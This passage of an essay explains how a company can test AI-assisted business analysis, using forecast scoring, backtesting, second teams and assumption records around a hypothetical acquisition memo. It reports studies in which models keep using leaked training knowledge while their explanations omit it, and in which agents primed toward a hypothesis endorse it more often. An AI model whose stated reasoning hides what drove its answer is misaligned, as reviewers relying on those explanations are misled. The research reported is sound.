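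This limits how much evidence a company can collect. If it redoes 30 of its 500 comparisons each month, it needs ten months to reach 300. If it changes models every four months, it never gets past 120 for any one model, and the bound never falls below about 2.5 per cent. That bound is just low enough for the €4,000 error but far too high for the €72,000 one. After a change, the company should return to its earlier level of checking until it has a new sample. It can also use the same set of planted errors before and after the change to see whether reviewers are catching fewer.

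Few published measurements exist of the errors that survive review. The airport data are the most extensive, but they cover X-ray images. The software company that tripled its code submissions let researchers publish its review and revert rates, but these don't show how many faults remained. For legal work, Williams finds no outside evidence on how often lawyers catch AI errors, although New York's guidance tells legal aid groups to track their own error rates. None of the research or company reports cited here gives the share of a company's AI business analysis that was still wrong after review. Some companies may measure this without publishing it.

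## Evidence for one-off decisions whose outcomes come late

Sampling works for 500 supplier comparisons a month, but a company makes too few acquisitions, market entries and large investments to sample them. Waiting to see whether decisions based on reviewed AI analysis turn out better than the company's other decisions would take decades.

### Why results alone cannot settle it

Suppose half of a company's acquisitions succeed, and it wants to know whether reviewed AI analysis raises the share to 60 per cent. It compares acquisitions made with the analysis and without it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs roughly this many acquisitions in each group:

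n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. The formula gives 385 acquisitions in each group, and a slightly more exact version gives 388. At ten acquisitions a year, filling one group would take almost 40 years, and filling both would take almost 80. Only a very large improvement would show up sooner. Detecting a rise from 50 to 80 per cent, for example, would take about 40 acquisitions in each group.

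Better review probably raises the success rate by less than ten percentage points, because success also depends on luck and on how well managers run the acquired business. Suppose acquisitions based on sound memos succeed 60 per cent of the time and those based on flawed memos 40 per cent. If better review raises the share of sound memos from 70 to 90 per cent, the success rate rises only from 54 to 58 per cent. A study would need about 2,400 acquisitions in each group to detect that difference.

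The company also doesn't learn how the targets it turned down would have performed under its ownership. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute get around this problem by using a strategy game, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens, which a company can't do with a purchase.

Companies therefore often judge how they made a decision instead. The best-known support for this comes from *Does decision process matter?* (Dean and Sharfman, 1996), which followed 52 decisions in 24 companies and allowed for how favourable the business environment was. Decisions were more effective when managers gathered and analysed information, and less effective when they pursued hidden agendas. But the study did not assign processes at random, and well-run companies may both analyse more and carry out their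 decisions better. *Revisiting strategic decision success* also links a formal process to success, but its evidence is much weaker. It classifies 16 famous corporate decisions from the 1990s after their results were known, and knowing that a decision failed can easily make its process look careless.

### Scoring forecasts that come due soon

Before the purchase, an analyst can check the sensor memo's sources and redo its calculations. Nobody can test 20 years of growth in advance, but the analysts can forecast related events whose outcomes will be known within months. The company can then score those forecasts.

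The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Here are four invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's sales rise next quarter | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
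| Its largest customer renews in spring | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| European sensor sales grow by at least 3% this year | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Its main rival cuts prices by June | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The average is 0.31, worse than answering 50 per cent every time, mainly because the analysts were so confident about the customer. Analysts can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. An analyst who believes an event is 70 per cent likely expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70 per cent, but 0.30 if she reports 100.

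A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of all the events happen, an analyst who always answers 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose between targets. Another analyst, who gives half the events a 90 per cent chance and the rest 30 per cent, is equally well calibrated if the events in each half happen at those rates, but she gets a better score of 0.15. Statisticians call this difference *resolution*. It is one of three components into which the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the score in 1973, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains.

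If each of ten memos contained ten forecasts, the company would have 100 results within about a year. That is enough to show that a team is badly overconfident, but not to choose between similar AI tools. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven AI models' forecasts of 104 football matches and found no statistically significant difference between any of the 21 pairs of models after correcting for the number of comparisons.

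Forecasts that depend on the same event provide even less evidence. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster can bet on one election result, make every other forecast fit it, and have an even chance of an excellent score. Similarly, a tool that assumed a strong European economy in all ten memos could look very accurate because that one assumption turned out to be right.

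### How far forecasting skill carries over

AI systems now forecast short-range events very well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, in which hundreds of entrants forecast a season's events, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

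The claim of parity is weakened by the age of the human data. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses statistical extrapolation to cover the time since. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters' performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but FRI acknowledges the same limitation and plans a new round with human forecasters.

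*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports the test closest to a business decision. While 30 technology projects were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors predicted which would raise more. The human forecasts had correlations with the final ranking of between 0.04 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model put about 79 per cent of pairs of projects in the right order, and the best human forecaster about 60 per cent. Combining people with AI did no better than the best model alone.

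This casts doubt on the expectation that a manager's judgement will improve an AI's forecast. But with only 30 outcomes, the model's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers also identified the best model after the results were in, whereas a company has to choose one beforehand. Kickstarter backers decide within weeks, which made the test possible but makes it unlike an acquisition, whose outcome comes much later.

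The committee needs to know how much the sensor maker will earn over many years if the company buys it, and how much of that the purchase will cause. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" than on ordinary questions when FRI tested them about a year before the article. Experts at FRI expect gradual improvement. Long-range forecasts are harder to assess because researchers would have to wait decades for the results, but people do become less accurate the further ahead they forecast. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. A good record of forecasting next quarter's sales is therefore a reason to trust the memo's next quarterly forecast, but only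 weak support for its forecast of growth in 2040.

### Testing the method on past decisions

A company could avoid the wait by testing its current method on past decisions. It would give the analysts and the AI tool only the documents available before a purchase in, say, 2019, then compare their recommendation with the result. The test could mislead if the AI model's training data includes information about the result.

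Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did better on questions whose answers they could have seen in training than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap overall, ranging from 91 per cent for business questions to 33 per cent for politics. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem, since more than 98 per cent of the audited explanations did not mention later events.

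Even a little leaked knowledge distorts the test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leak as pulling a forecast part of the way towards the truth. Suppose a model without leaked knowledge would give a purchase a 40 per cent chance of failing, and it failed. The Brier score is 0.36. If a faint memory of the news pulls the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70 per cent, the score falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the false improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would bring. In their model, the distortion is greatest for surprising outcomes that the training data covered heavily, so famous failed mergers are among the worst test cases.

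The effect can be large in finance. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, reduced five small models' use of remembered share prices in simulated trading on past data. The most affected model's average return fell by 67.1 per cent.

A common check for whether a model has memorised outcomes is to compare its accuracy before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable, because a model's legitimate background knowledge also goes out of date. Four of five leading models failed it on questions they could not have memorised. A better comparison is with a similar model that cannot have seen the outcomes.

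Documents used to test a method on past decisions can also contain information from after the decision. Paleka and colleagues found that search engines return pages with later information even when the user restricts the dates. They also cite Enron, which restated several years of earnings, and many databases no longer carry the original figures. A company testing its method on old deals should therefore use the files it saved at the time and switch off web search.

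The safest test cases are decisions made after the model's release that never reached the news, but few of these will have results yet. Older cases still allow a narrower test of whether reviewers catch a known error. If the company knows that a 2019 purchase memo left out a row of costs, it can check whether its current reviewers notice. Knowing how the purchase turned out would help the model much less in this test. Reviewers who remember the case should not take part.

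### A second team, and an attack on the first

Before buying the sensor maker, the company could give a second team the same question and documents but not the memo. If this team uses a discount rate of 11 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, it will value the target at €89 million instead of €114 million. Either change alone would lower the value to €100 million, so the committee knows it has to debate both rates, although the comparison doesn't show which team is right.

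Competent analysts often disagree. In one exercise, 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence that they did, and nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents, running almost 5,000 analyses on this and two other datasets. An AI auditor rejected about a third as invalid, but the results of the rest still differed, sometimes even in the direction of an effect.

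Agents whose instructions encouraged them to look for supporting results endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than sceptical agents, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found a stronger effect of beliefs, since agents given opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data.

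An analyst can easily manufacture support for a deal by rerunning an AI tool until it recommends the purchase. If the tool does so in 30 per cent of its runs, an analyst who runs it ten times has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable memo. The company should require analysts to report every run and the instructions they used. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends repeating an analysis many times with models from at least two providers. This shows how much the answer varies, but agreement among the runs is weaker evidence than it looks because different models make many of the same mistakes.

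A second team can also attack the recommendation directly, for example with a *premortem*, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues, described in *The premortem* on Jason Collins's blog, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown in one of five ways. The premortem lowered students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but it could also make a committee abandon a good purchase.

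The popular claim that imagining failure makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying its causes goes beyond the evidence. Collins points out that the 1989 study behind the claim never assessed the quality of the reasons people gave. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) says that people doing a premortem tend to blame bad luck and other outside causes instead of their own mistakes. A manager running one on the sensor memo could ask for at least one failure the company itself would have caused, such as by not reading the customer contracts.

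### Finding the assumption that would reverse the decision

The committee also needs to know which disagreements matter. A *switching value* is the value of an assumption at which an option stops being worth its cost. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), guidance for British officials, gives the example of a project that needs an initial investment of £2 million and has a net value of £582,000. The switching value of the investment is therefore £2.582 million, so the cost could rise by 29 per cent before the project stopped being worthwhile.

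The sensor maker purchase has a much thinner margin for error. At €110 million, it stops being worthwhile if next year's cash flow is below €7.7 million instead of €8 million, if long-run growth is below 2.7 per cent, or if the discount rate is above 10.3 per cent. Testing one assumption at a time makes the valuation look safer than it is. With cash flow of €7.9 million, growth of 2.9 per cent and a discount rate of 10.1 per cent, none of the three reaches its switching value, yet the company is worth only €109.7 million.

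The same method works for events. If losing the largest customer would cut cash flow by a third, the target would then be worth about €76 million. The purchase stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing that customer exceeds about 11 per cent. The company could improve on a forecast by asking the customer about its plans or making the purchase conditional on a renewed contract.

### The record behind the sensor memo

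British government analysts have guidance on keeping such evidence in the Government Analysis Function's book on quality assurance, *The AQuA Book* (2025). A draft of its chapter *Definitions and concepts* describes an assumptions log, a register of assumptions that have been assessed for risk and that a responsible group has signed off. Another draft chapter, *Analysis*, calls for analysts to keep traceable records of their checks, changes and decisions.

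The record for the sensor memo could fit on one page. Suppose this time that the spreadsheet is correct and the trade report does give 3 per cent for Europe.

| Assumption | Who checked it, and how | Status | Purchase no longer worth €110 million if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow of €8 million next year | Second analyst rebuilt the sum from the accounts | Calculation verified | Below €7.7 million |
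| Growth of 3% for good | First analyst opened the trade report | Verified as the report's five-year forecast; later growth is a judgement | Below 2.7% |
| Discount rate of 10% | Manager compared it with three earlier deals | Judgement | Above 10.3% |
| Largest customer stays | Nobody | Not verified | Chance of loss above 11% |

Below the table, the record should list:

- the AI model and version, the instructions and the number of runs, including discarded ones
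- the folders in the data room that nobody opened
- the second team's valuation and any objection that the manager overruled
- the short-range forecasts, with their probabilities and the dates on which they come due
- the name of the person who accepted each unverified assumption

With this page, an executive could tell the board that a second analyst had verified the cash-flow calculation, that the manager had judged the discount rate, and that nobody had checked whether the largest customer would stay. She could add that a one-in-nine chance of losing that customer would be enough to reverse the decision.

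One objection is that the record will become a formality. Analysts under pressure will write "verified" beside figures they only glanced at, and a neat table may reassure the committee more than an untidy memo would. The record could even be worse than none, because an AI tool can fill in all of it in seconds.

An outsider can redo a random sample of the checks before the committee meets. Suppose a full record has 20 entries marked "verified" and he repeats three of them. If four of the 20 are false, he has about a 51 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, his chance is 15 per cent, but it rises to 80 per cent over ten memos with one false entry each. A company that makes too few acquisitions to judge by their results can still find out within a year whether its people do the checks they record. The outsider can't verify the discount rate this way, but he can check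 the manager's comparison against the three earlier deals.
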